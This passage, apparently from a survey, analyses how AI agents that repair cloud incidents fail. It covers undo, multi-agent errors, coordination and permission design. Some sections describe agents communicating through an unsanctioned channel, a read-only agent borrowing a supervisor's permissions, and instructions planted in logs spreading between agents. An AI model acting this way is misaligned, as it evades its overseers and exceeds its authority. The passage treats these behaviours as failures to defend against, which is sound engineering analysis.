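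On ITBench, undo made no difference to the number of tasks solved. In eight of the nine tasks that STRATUS solved, restarting the failing pods was enough, because the tool that injected the fault didn't recognise the new pods. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting pods may not work for real faults that persist, and the payment incident is an example. They add that without undo, side effects too small to trigger an alert could build up.

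STRATUS could retry up to nine times. It retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab tasks, and at least five times in more than 30%. On a live service, users would have been exposed to every failed attempt. The evaluation reports success, time and cost, but not how severe the hidden states became, so it is stronger evidence that undo helps solve more tasks than that undo limits harm.

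### Newer models and noisier systems

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are now old, but a later benchmark, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), gives results for STRATUS on models from 2026. The researchers, several of whom also worked on STRATUS, ran four combinations of agent and model three times on each of 90 problems. They repeated the tests with "noise", meaning brief disturbances that had nothing to do with the fault, such as an unrelated pod restarting.

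| Agent and model | Mitigated without noise | Mitigated with noise |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

SREGym hides the tools that inject faults and checks the live system instead of the alerts, which should close the loophole that made restarts so successful on ITBench. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 mitigated 83.3% of the 34 problems taken from the two older benchmarks.

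Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for the agent's first place in the quiet system. But they didn't test a version without undo, and the agent's lead over Claude Code was about eight runs in 270, which could easily be chance.

With noise, STRATUS lost 17 points and Claude Code lost none. This seems to be partly because STRATUS had too little time to retry. When its initial diagnosis was wrong, it made an average of 3.8 attempts in the quiet system but only 1.6 in the noisy one, where it often ran out of its 30 minutes. The commit rule may also contribute. STRATUS could undo a good repair if a passing disturbance sets off an alert just as the agent measures severity, or keep a bad repair if a disturbance ends at that moment.

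Claude Code also did better on the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as a faulty disk. Without noise, it mitigated 74.4% of them, compared with 59.0% for STRATUS. With noise, it mitigated 76.9%, compared with 30.8% for STRATUS. So a system built around undo doesn't always repair the most problems. These scores don't measure how much damage each agent did along the way.

### How often undo works

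The proof assumes that undo always succeeds. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) measured how often it does in 500 trials of GuardedAct, a system that tests each repair and its rollback in an isolated copy before touching the real services. When a repair failed its health check, GuardedAct rolled it back successfully in 90% of cases, compared with 55% for a language model that made repairs directly. GuardedAct harmed previously healthy services in 5.2% of trials, and the unguarded model did so in 25.6%.

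Even a 90% success rate is low for an agent that relies on repeated attempts. If each undo fails with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With five failed repairs, the chance that at least one undo fails is 41% if $q = 0.1$ and 95% if $q = 0.45$. After one failed undo, the guarantee no longer holds, and the next attempt starts from a state that nobody planned for. Rates will differ between systems, and restoring a Kubernetes setting may be much more reliable than these figures suggest, but a team should measure its own rate before it lets an agent retry freely.

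*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people using an agent system's recovery feature during real work, usually with a coding agent. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully recovered the work in one of 15 reports. These counts can't be read as failure rates, because 98 of the 128 reports rest only on public bug trackers, where people write mostly when something breaks.

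A user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit by the agent and lost their own unsaved changes with it. In Kilo Code, another coding tool, a user found that the "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. The same gap would be serious in operations, where a supervisor could report that it had undone a repair while a specialist's part of it stayed in place. To prevent this, every agent's writes have to go onto the same stack.

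### Ways to make an action reversible

Designers can replace some irreversible actions with versions that can be undone. The simplest method is to keep the data the agent is trying to delete. A soft delete, like the one Railway introduced for volumes, keeps it for a set time. STRATUS does much the same for files by moving them to a backup volume. Both methods use storage, and neither suits data that the company must destroy. If the incident is a full disk, moving files to another disk helps, but a soft delete doesn't, because it frees no space until the waiting period ends.

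Compensation is a new action that makes up for an earlier one, such as a refund for a wrong payment. *POLAR* traces its use in long sequences of steps to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, who called such a sequence a saga. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations for the other three in reverse:

$$T_1,\ T_2,\ T_3,\ C_3,\ C_2,\ C_1.$$

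In SagaLLM, a recent system for language models, the model writes the compensating actions while it plans the work, so they are only as good as its plan.

Compensation is weaker than undo. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes it as a separate operation that needs its own permissions, can fail and may not reverse every consequence. A refund that takes three days doesn't help a customer whose rent payment bounced in the meantime. An agent may also repeat an action instead of compensating for it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes agents that restart after a crash, replay their steps and duplicate a payment. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If one of those records proves wrong, the company knows which payments to refund.

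An agent may also need permission to compensate, and waiting for it can do further harm. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a policy in which permission for an action includes permission for its compensation if the conditions for the action no longer hold. Under this policy, an engineer who approves the payment rollback also approves returning to the newer release if the rollback fails.

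For an action with no good compensation, such as an email to customers, the remaining option is to delay it. *Cordon* (2026) describes software that lets an agent prepare outside effects but releases them only after checking the whole task. For example, an agent could draft the message about the outage early, and the software would send it only after the repair had committed. The repair itself can't be delayed this way, because it has to run on the live service before anyone can see whether it helps.

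Few systems offer any of this. The survey found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. Hapuarachchi found that none of 38 agent systems in general use could compensate for effects outside the system, although three of 12 research systems had tested such compensation.

### When undo can replace review

Reversibility lowers the need for review because it shrinks the loss from a harmful action. The earlier calculation for soft deletes assumed that recovery always works. To allow for failures, let $h$ be the harm done before the undo takes effect, $L$ the full loss without it, and $q$ the chance that the undo fails or that nobody notices the mistake in time. The expected loss from a harmful action is then

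$$L_{\text{rev}} = (1-q)\,h + q\,L.$$

In the earlier volume example, $h$ was $30,000 and $L$ was $2 million, and review wasn't worth its $495 cost as long as undo never failed. If undo fails one time in ten, $L_{\text{rev}}$ is $227,000 and review prevents a loss of about $2,700, well above its cost. Review breaks even when undo fails about 0.57% of the time.

Review can cost more than it saves when a change is less drastic. Suppose a bad change to the payment service's settings costs $2,500 if the agent undoes it within five minutes and $100,000 if it can't. If the change has a 5% chance of causing harm and undo fails one time in ten, review by the same reviewer prevents a loss of about $370 on average but costs $488. The agent can reasonably make this change without review, even though an undo that fails this often would be far too unreliable for the deletion.

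A team can measure how reliable its undo is more easily than how often its agent is wrong, because it can rehearse restorations on copies of the system. To show with 95% confidence that undo fails less than 0.57% of the time, it would need about 525 successful restorations in a row. Rehearsals don't show whether anyone would notice a mistake in time, or how much harm it would do before the undo. That earlier harm was why repair after execution left so many runs unsafe in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

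## How supervisor-and-specialist systems fail

Undoing a bad repair restores the system but leaves the mistaken diagnosis in place. Any of the agents may have made that mistake. For example, a specialist might misread a log and the supervisor might copy the error into its next brief, so that several agents soon treat it as fact. Other failures come from the agents' dependence on each other or from the permissions they share.

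### What researchers find in failed runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) give the best-known classification of multi-agent failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human experts read 150 traces closely and identified 14 kinds of failure. The experts agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.88). A language model then labelled the full collection.

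| Category | Share of failures | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not knowing when to stop (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.35% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking partly or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

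The models were of the GPT-4o generation and the tasks were mostly programming, mathematics and general assistance, so the shares may be different in operations. They also measure how often each failure happened, not how much damage it did. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in well over half of both successful and failed runs. Repeating a query can be sensible when the system is changing, so repeated steps, the most common entry in the table, may be one of the less harmful ones.

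The labels are also uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several model judges the same final answers and the same correct answers, and the judges still disagreed about what had caused the failures.

Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev, a group of agents organised like a small software company. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Checking the finished program against the original objective raised it by 15.6 points. Neither fix needed a better model, which suggests that the system's design caused some of the failures.

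*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer taxonomy, which covers groups of agents that debate. Each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and then answers again. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the taxonomy is based on the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. The researchers also examined 500 successful debates for comparison.

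| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups reasoned badly about as often as failed ones, and 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error, but the successful groups recovered. This finding is partly circular, since a group that keeps a wrong framing to the end will usually give a wrong answer. The failed debates were also labelled from summaries of what went wrong, while the model that labelled the successful debates didn't know how they had ended. Knowing the outcome doesn't seem to have inflated every label, though, because faulty reasoning was no more common in the failed debates.

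Giving the agents access to evidence helped most. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference, and neither did giving them explicit roles. Adding a hierarchy made the groups change their answers less often without improving accuracy. Debates among open models are very different from responding to an outage, but the result is consistent with the research on review, where new evidence helped more than rereading.

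### Information lost or distorted between agents

The payment incident can illustrate five ways in which information goes wrong on its way between the supervisor and its specialists.

| Failure | Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague brief | The supervisor writes "check the payment service" and names no servers, times or question | A long general report, or an answer to a different question | Code rejects a brief with empty fields, and the specialist may ask before it starts |
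| Wrong specialist | Calls to the database are slow, so the supervisor asks only the database specialist | "Nothing abnormal", from an agent whose tools can't see the payment servers' memory | Each specialist lists what it can't observe |
| Lossy summary | The specialist drops the time at which memory began to climb | The supervisor asks again, or two summaries conflict | Every finding links to its query, and the raw output stays available |
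| Early hypothesis | Every brief mentions the supervisor's theory about high demand | No specialist reports any evidence against it | Neutral questions, and at least one brief on a rival theory |
| Guess presented as a finding | The supervisor fills a gap with a likely explanation | A claim with no query behind it | Separate fields for facts, inferences and unknowns |

A brief can look precise and still be vague. Krentsel and colleagues write that a written requirement can differ from what people want because it omits something, is ambiguous, contains a conflict or has gone out of date. Their example of ambiguity is "Prioritize VIP traffic", which a networking team and a billing team may interpret differently. Conflicts are harder to notice. If the supervisor asks a repair agent to restore payments quickly and lose no orders, a restart may restore payments quickly but lose orders, and the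 agent will have to guess which request matters more.

Few published measurements show how often supervisors pick the wrong specialist. The closest comes from *MASLab* (2025), which examined a system that starts by recruiting other agents, listing them in a set format. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting errors caused more than half of all failures on two of three question sets. Newer models make these errors less often, and ordinary code can catch the rest by validating the list before any work starts, but it can't tell whether the chosen specialist suits the problem.

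Cemri and colleagues describe a failure in which a necessary fact never reached the supervisor. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, a specialist had to log in to a user's account. The specialist's documentation required a phone number as the username, but the supervisor supplied an email address. The specialist reported that the login had failed without explaining the required format, and the supervisor didn't ask. After several attempts, the supervisor gave up on the task.

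A single agent can also lose evidence. *CTBench* (2026) tested agents on 126 diagnostic tasks in telecoms networks. OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, failed 66 of them. In many of the failures the researchers inspected, the agent had run relevant commands and seen useful evidence, but its final answer left out a cause, added an unnecessary one or identified the wrong device. A second agent failed 94 tasks, including 60 of the 66 that Codex failed, so switching to it would have avoided only six of Codex's failures. Handing work to another agent adds another point at which evidence can be lost.

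An agent can stick with an early, wrong hypothesis even after considering the right one. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) studied agents doing root-cause analysis (RCA). With its most accurate set of tools, the model Qwen3.7-Plus still picked the wrong cause in 16.4% of cases. Across the configurations studied, it had considered the true cause in 84–95% of the runs in which it blamed the wrong place. One tool gathered observations supporting a given candidate. When the agent used this tool on a wrong candidate, it kept that candidate 83% of the time.

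A supervisor makes this problem worse. If it asks three specialists for evidence that demand caused the slowdown, all three can return true statements that fit the theory, such as the rise in requests since 13:50. The supervisor then has three supporting reports and no reason to look at the release.

Other studies describe similar habits. The agent in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) often left files unexamined and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes agents that confirmed that connections between services were normal but did not go on to check routing or configuration. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) ran six open models through 48,000 simulated failure scenarios and sorted their reasoning failures into 16 types. Sticking to a first impression, choosing evidence arbitrarily and getting stuck all strongly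 predicted a wrong answer. The paper also reports that letting the models work as agents often helped little or made results worse, particularly for smaller models.

Strong models usually consider the true cause, so one useful remedy is to make the supervisor record why it rejected each candidate. In the payment incident, a reviewer could quickly challenge a weak reason such as "rejected the release because requests rose." Weaker models need different help because they may never consider the true cause, which happened in 41–51% of their runs with the most basic tools in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*.

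A guess presented as a finding is the most dangerous of the five failures, because the next agent has no reason to question it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial. In another case, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared.

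A diagnosis can also identify the right location but the wrong type of fault. When Qwen3.7-Plus located a fault correctly using all its tools, it named the right type only 55.7% of the time, often choosing whichever type matched the most prominent symptom. In a diagnosis of "high demand on the payment service", the location may therefore be more trustworthy than the fault type.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that an investigation record separate observed facts, with their source and time, from inferences, with their uncertainty, and from further queries that could decide between competing explanations. In the payment incident, the climb in memory on six servers since 13:05 is a fact, the claim that the release caused it is an inference, and comparing the two versions of the source code is the next query. This format also exposes lucky guesses. *Cloud-OpsBench* examined three investigations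 in which the agent named the right component and the right cause without collecting evidence for either. A benchmark that scores only the answer would give these investigations full marks, even though an engineer would have no evidence on which to approve a repair.

### How errors add up

Small error rates at each stage combine into a large one. Suppose the supervisor writes an adequate brief in 95% of incidents, the specialist finds the cause in 80%, its summary keeps the decisive fact in 90%, and the supervisor chooses the right repair in 95%. If these stages succeed or fail independently and nobody checks the results in between, the chance that all four succeed is

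$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.65.$$

So about a third of incidents go wrong, although the worst stage fails only a fifth of the time. A check that finds and corrects half of the specialist's wrong diagnoses would raise the overall success rate from 65% to 73%, while making the supervisor's choice of repair perfect would raise it only to 68%.

Assuming that the stages fail independently is convenient but probably wrong. With the same four rates, anywhere from 60% to 80% of incidents could go right at every stage. The total is 60% if no incident has more than one failure, and 80% if the other stages fail only on incidents that the specialist also gets wrong.

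One error seems to make others more likely. Pitre and colleagues compared debates at the same round and of similar length. Agents that had agreed too early later ignored a tool's result 2.79 times as often as the baseline, and a correction 1.62 times as often. When errors cluster like this, more runs are free of errors than if errors were independent. But the runs that go wrong contain several mistakes, so correcting one may not be enough.

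Multiplying the rates also assumes that no later stage repairs an earlier mistake. The successful debates show that such repairs are common, and a supervisor can encourage them by testing each answer before building on it. These tests matter because a specialist that names the wrong cause doesn't crash, and *MAESTRO* found that incorrect runs often finish without any error signal. A company that monitors its agents only for crashes and timeouts will miss most of these failures.

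### Failures of the structure

A supervisor that makes every final decision is a single point of failure. Suppose three specialists each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, and the system takes the majority view. The majority is wrong in

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

of cases. Now suppose a supervisor reads their answers and makes the decision, and its own mistakes spoil 10% of decisions. The system fails in $1 - 0.9 \times 0.972 \approx 12.5\%$ of cases, and no number of extra specialists can bring that below 10%.

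The supervisor's decisions need the most checking, but that is not a reason to replace it with a vote. Specialists with different tools answer different questions, so they often have nothing to vote on. A bad supervisor leaves signs, such as briefs that contradict each other or stray from the original alert, and a reviewer that sees the raw evidence can notice them. A supervisor that stops running gives the reviewer nothing to check, so a timer outside it should call a person, who can continue from a saved record of the investigation.

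Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, measured how the topology affects a group's ability to cope with faulty members. Their agents answered questions over several rounds, each seeing the previous answers of the agents linked to it, and then voted. In every round, each agent had a probability $p$ of giving a random answer. If $F(p)$ is the group's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

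$$R = \frac{1}{F(0)} \int_0^1 F(p)\,dp,$$

which is its average accuracy across all error rates divided by its accuracy when nothing goes wrong. A group that solves 80% of problems without faults and averages 60% across the range scores 0.75. A group that solves 40% and averages 32% scores 0.80, so a high score doesn't mean that a group is good at its work.

In tests on 30 random topologies, groups of agents stayed much more accurate than a single agent at the same error rates, and resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. In one comparison, a hierarchy was more resilient than a centralised layout with the same number of agents and links. *ResMAS* then trained a model to design topologies and rewrote each agent's prompt to suit its position. The table compares the result with two other methods, for ten agents and ten links.

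| Method | What it adjusts | Resilience, mathematics | Resilience, chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Designer | Links only | 0.490 | 0.707 |
| OPRO | Prompts only, with random links | 0.785 | 0.661 |
| ResMAS | Links and prompts | 0.813 | 0.798 |

On mathematics, most of the difference seems to come from the prompts, since OPRO does nearly as well with random links. One of the improved prompts tells an agent to use its neighbours' answers but be wary of misleading ones. But on chess, adjusting the prompts alone was the weakest method. The methods also generate prompts differently, so the table doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the prompts from that of the links.

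The experiment is less relevant to an operations group than its subject suggests. Its failing agents gave random answers, which are easier to outvote than a plausible wrong diagnosis that two agents share. All agents had the same chance of failing and took part in the same vote, so the experiment did not test what happens when the one agent with the final say fails. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* lists shared benchmarks for resilience among the main gaps in the field.

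Topology, meaning which agents are allowed to inform which others, also matters for finding faults afterwards. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), methods for diagnosing failed groups of agents rely mainly on traces and don't explicitly take the topology into account. For example, a trace can show that a repair agent didn't use the result of a memory check, but an investigator needs the topology to tell whether that result could have reached the agent.

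Delegation can also go on without end. The cause is usually that an agent may pass on its task and has no rule for stopping, and the sign is a growing number of briefs without new findings. Suppose every agent may hand parts of its work to three others, to a depth of four. The group then grows to

$$1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121$$

agents. A limit of ten queries per agent, which looks strict, would allow 1,210 queries, possibly against a service that is already overloaded. The limit should therefore apply to the whole incident, with each agent dividing its own allowance among the agents it briefs. Code can also refuse a brief that repeats an earlier question about the same servers and the same period. The opposite mistake, stopping too early, makes up 6.2% of the failures in the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues, so an agent that runs out of budget should report what it hasn't checked instead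 of declaring the matter settled.

A check may also be missed because each agent assumes that another has done it. Before the payment rollback, someone has to establish that release 41 didn't change how the service stores payments. The specialist that compared the source code was looking for a memory problem and left storage to the repair agent. The repair agent treats the question as answered because a specialist has read the code. The supervisor sees two competent reports and approves the rollback. The sign of this failure is a precondition that every agent mentions but none has evidence for. To prevent it, the supervisor can assign each check to one named agent, and code can treat any check without a recorded result as not done. Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem by itself, because each new one gives the others another reason to assume that somebody has looked.

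All of this assumes that messages pass through the supervisor, but specialists may also communicate outside it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the August 2026 report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The report found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's evaluation agents, running in separate sandboxes, had communicated through an unsanctioned channel.

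### Safe changes that are harmful together

Two agents can cause an outage together by making changes that would each be safe alone. Suppose the payment service needs five of its eight servers to carry the load. A repair agent takes two servers offline for a rollback, which would leave six. At the same moment, an agent that saves money on quiet services removes two others, which would also leave six. Only four servers remain, so payments fail. Each agent counted the servers correctly, but its count was out of date by the time it acted.

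STRATUS prevents this by letting only one agent write at a time. That rule makes unrelated changes wait for each other. It also covers only STRATUS's own agents, while a large company may have several agent systems and many engineers changing the same cloud account.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, give an example of two agents with conflicting goals for one virtual machine. Agent A wants to destroy the machine permanently. Agent B wants to replace it by destroying it and creating a new one. If B destroys it first, A's command fails because the machine is gone. B then creates the new machine, and A tries again and destroys the replacement. If A goes first, B finds the machine gone and creates a new one, which defeats A's goal. The outcome depends on timing, and neither agent can learn from the error messages that the other exists.

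The CloudWeaver system sits between the agents and the cloud provider and examines every operation before the provider receives it. It keeps a global graph of the company's cloud, in which the nodes are resources such as machines, disks and networks, and the links are the dependencies between them. Each session, meaning one agent or person working on one goal, has a view limited to its own resources and the shared ones it may use. An agent therefore doesn't react to another team's half-finished work. But the cause of an incident may lie in a resource outside that view, so a diagnostic agent would probably need a wider one.

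When an agent requests a change, CloudWeaver handles it in five steps:

1. It checks the request against the session's view, to make sure that the resources exist and that the session may use them.
2. It works out which resources and limits the change would affect in the global graph.
3. It locks the affected resources and reserves any capacity that the change needs.
4. If it gets the locks and the capacity, it sends the request to the provider. Otherwise it rejects, queues or retries the request, according to the company's policy, and reports which other operation is in the way and what that operation is for.
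5. It updates the global graph and the affected views with the provider's response.

CloudWeaver's locks follow the way cloud resources are nested. When an agent creates a machine in a subnet (a section of a network), CloudWeaver locks the new machine exclusively and marks the subnet as having work in progress. Another agent can create a different machine there at the same time, but nobody can delete the subnet until both have finished.

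Reservations deal with limits that several agents share, such as a regional quota of processors or the number of free addresses in a subnet. In the payment example, the service has $8 - 5 = 3$ servers to spare. The repair agent reserves two, which leaves one, so the second agent's request for two has to wait. But the limits that Li and colleagues describe are limits of the cloud itself, and somebody at the company would have to write the rule that payments need five servers.

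Locks alone wouldn't settle the dispute over the virtual machine, because the agents would take turns and the second could still destroy what the first had built. The report in step 4 is more useful because the blocked agent learns from it that somebody is pursuing an incompatible goal. The company should decide which goal takes priority, so an agent that receives such a report about a production machine should normally escalate.

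Li and colleagues tested CloudWeaver on Azure with six operations from three sessions. Two of the operations added different subnets to the same network. Azure doesn't allow both at once, even though they look independent.

| Way of running the operations | Time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
| All at once, as soon as each seems ready | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
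| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

On one small trace, CloudWeaver ran the two conflicting operations in turn and let unrelated ones overlap, which took 22.6% less time than running everything in sequence. Azure catches the conflict in this test by itself, though a request fails. The test didn't include the dispute over the virtual machine or any conflict that the provider would have let through, the cases where coordination could prevent harm. The researchers also used formal methods to prove that the locking protocol never lets operations block each other forever. The proof doesn't cover the rules for which operations conflict, and CloudWeaver needs a correct set of these rules for every provider.

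CloudWeaver can coordinate only the changes that pass through it. An engineer who logs in to the provider directly, or an agent that finds another credential, can still make changes that conflict with everyone else's.

### Borrowed permissions

A specialist that lacks permission to take an action can still make it happen by asking an agent that has permission. Suppose the log specialist has read-only access, while the supervisor can restart servers. The specialist writes in its report that the database server must be restarted at once. The supervisor trusts its specialists' reports, so it orders the restart. The platform accepts the command because the supervisor is authorized to issue it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide authority uses it on behalf of someone with less.

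A supervisor fails when it treats a specialist's report as an order to carry out. This failure is hard to rule out because it looks much like ordinary delegation, in which the supervisor uses the report as evidence for its own proposal and that proposal then goes through review. Read-only specialists are supposed to recommend repairs, and a supervisor that ignored them would be useless. A warning sign is a change whose only justification is that another agent asked for it.

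The supervisor in AppWorld holds the user's account details, and the specialists have to ask for them. This keeps passwords out of most agents' contexts, but it also means the supervisor has to judge every request. If it had handed over whatever a specialist asked for, separating the agents would have given little protection.

Code can limit the damage by carrying the origin of a task along with it. An action should then run only if it falls within what the person or alert that started the task allows, what the supervisor may do, and what the acting agent may do:

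$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{origin}} \cap P_{\text{supervisor}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}.$$

An alert about payments might authorise only restarts and rollbacks of the payment service. A specialist's request to restart the database would then fail, even if the supervisor agreed and the repair agent held the right credentials. The supervisor would have to ask a person to widen the task. This will sometimes delay a correct repair, because the cause of an incident often lies outside the service that raised the alert.

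The supervisor also shouldn't pass on its own credentials. A separate program can issue a temporary credential for one approved change, as AWS does for its operations agent. In the AOI runtime, the supervising agent has no access to the running system, so it can't pass any on, although it can still direct the agent that has access.

### Instructions hidden in logs and tickets

Operations agents read a lot of text that outsiders can influence. Logs record what customers and other programs send to a service, and in many companies anyone can open a ticket. Someone can plant instructions in this text, and a language model may follow them as if they came from the supervisor. Web pages and messages from other companies' systems carry the same risk.

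A group of agents can spread the problem. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which harmful information spread quickly through groups and one compromised agent was enough to undermine the whole system. In a supervisor-and-specialist design, the specialist's summary carries the text to the supervisor. The text no longer looks like part of a log, and it comes from an agent that the supervisor has reason to trust. With borrowed permissions, a line that a read-only agent found could then lead to a change in production.

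No known instruction to the model prevents this reliably, so designers have to assume that a specialist will sometimes be misled. The agent that reads outside text should have no write access and no credentials worth stealing. As far as possible, its answer should consist of fields that code can check, such as a time, a number or the name of an existing server. If the supervisor needs the original wording, that wording should be marked as a quotation from an outside source, with the source named. A program can also compare each recommendation with the specialist's brief. If an agent asked to look for memory errors requests a change to access rights, outside text has probably misled it.

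These measures don't stop false data, because a planted log entry can contain a valid time and server name. For any change that needs review, the supervisor should check the finding against measurements that the author of the text couldn't have influenced. If someone files a ticket blaming the payment servers' memory, for example, the supervisor can check the platform's own memory readings.

The last line of defence is the same as for honest mistakes: a short list of allowed actions, fixed checks, and approval for dangerous actions. The recorded attacks that Waghmare and Sufi examined showed that approval alone leaves gaps, even when reviewers don't click "yes" out of habit. When a team finds planted instructions, it should discard the affected agents' contexts and notes and restart the investigation from the raw measurements. Otherwise the instructions may survive in a summary that the next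 agent reads.

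## What agents in use may do, and what their results show

A mistaken or misled agent does the most damage when it can change a live system, as some commercial agents already can. AWS's operations agent can make changes that an operator approves, and Microsoft's Azure agent can act with or without approval. Researchers have published far more tests of agents that advise than of agents that act, and almost none of these tests measured the effect on a real service.

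### The audit of 22 systems

Zhao and colleagues searched academic libraries and preprint servers up to August 2026 and followed citations from earlier surveys. They audited 22 systems that use a language model for an operations task. Each had an evaluation clear enough to show which stage of incident handling it covered and how much authority the system used. They excluded untested designs and claims that appeared only in marketing. They call this set a curated corpus, so its counts don't estimate what share of all agents in use have write access.

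The audit rates authority by what a system did in its tests, whatever its design might allow. It also grades the evidence.

| Grade | Kind of evaluation | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0: concept | None | The design is feasible | Whether it works |
| E1: benchmark | Constructed data or deliberately injected faults | How systems compare on the same tasks | How they handle natural failures |
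| E2: production replay | Real past incidents, examined afterwards | Performance on a realistic mix of incidents | How much the result owes to hindsight |
| E3: deployment or user study | People use the system, or it runs beside them | People use it | Whether outcomes improve |
| E4: controlled outcome | A live trial or comparison that measures recovery and adverse effects | Whether the service did better | – |

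The next table counts each system once, under the highest grade the audit gives it.

| Authority | Systems | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only (level 1) | 14 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Read-only investigation (level 2) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Supervised changes (level 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pre-approved changes without a new decision (level 4) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Twelve of the systems diagnose faults, and only four deal with mitigation. Of those four, one writes repair scripts but doesn't run them, and another offers drafts and guidance while a person makes every change. The other two, Nissist and STRATUS, make changes themselves.

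Nissist turns troubleshooting guides and records of past repairs into steps, runs the steps its tools support, and passes the rest to an engineer. It was tested in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, which is too small to reveal rare harm and includes no analysis of rollback. The Nissist paper's title calls the system a "copilot", a term the audit uses only for level 1, so placing it at level 4 depends on how one interprets the steps it runs automatically. STRATUS has been tested only on benchmarks.

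AWS's agent makes supervised changes, but the row for that level is empty because product documentation without a published evaluation doesn't qualify for the audit. Research is lacking on what may be the most common way to let an agent make changes.

The 12 systems with E3 evidence also need careful reading, because Zhao and colleagues say that a grade should apply only to the part of a system that researchers tested. RCACopilot, one of the 12, had a deployed component that collected diagnostic data, while its language model's diagnoses were tested on a year of past incidents. The deployment shows that the collector was useful but provides little evidence about the diagnoses.

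### Why stronger authority has weaker evidence

Zhao and colleagues conclude that evidence is thinner for agents with more authority. Their counts only partly support this, since about half the systems at every level that has any systems have E3 evidence, and two systems are too few to establish a trend. But E3 evidence is much more useful for judging an adviser than an agent that makes repairs. A year of use shows whether engineers find an adviser's suggestions worth reading, but not whether a repair agent caused outages.

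A read-only agent can also be tested safely in shadow mode, where it investigates live incidents alongside the people handling them, but nobody acts on its answers. If the agent proposes rolling back the payment release at 14:26 and the engineers do so at 14:40, the company can see that the agent proposed the right repair 14 minutes earlier. If the agent had proposed a different repair, nobody would know whether it would have worked, because nobody ran it. To find out, the company would have to let the agent act on a service that customers depend on, which would expose them to the errors the trial is meant to count.

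Narya, a system that predates language-model agents, predicts failures that would affect virtual machines and takes preventive action, choosing from a small, fixed set of measures. According to Zhao and colleagues, its evidence includes nine experiments in production and a comparison of outcomes over fifteen months. Its result is the only E4 result in the literature they reviewed.

Narya's evaluation measured what happened to the service, while evaluations of the newer agents mostly measure whether an answer was right, how fast it came or whether engineers liked it. SCELM, a language-model system that assesses software changes, has an eleven-month operating record, but it doesn't measure a direct operational outcome.

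Such a comparison was practical for Narya because the same decision recurs across many similar machines, the possible actions are few, and software can measure the result automatically. The payment incident may happen only once, so engineers can't handle it in two ways and compare the outcomes. Narya's result is therefore good evidence for automating narrow, repeated repairs, but it doesn't show whether a language model can safely choose between a restart and a rollback in an unfamiliar incident.

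### Reports from operators

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* gathers results from four agents in production use. Its single author worked from abstracts and used a language model to apply his criteria, so the paper gives the main figures but not many of their definitions.

| System | Time in use | Reported results | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|
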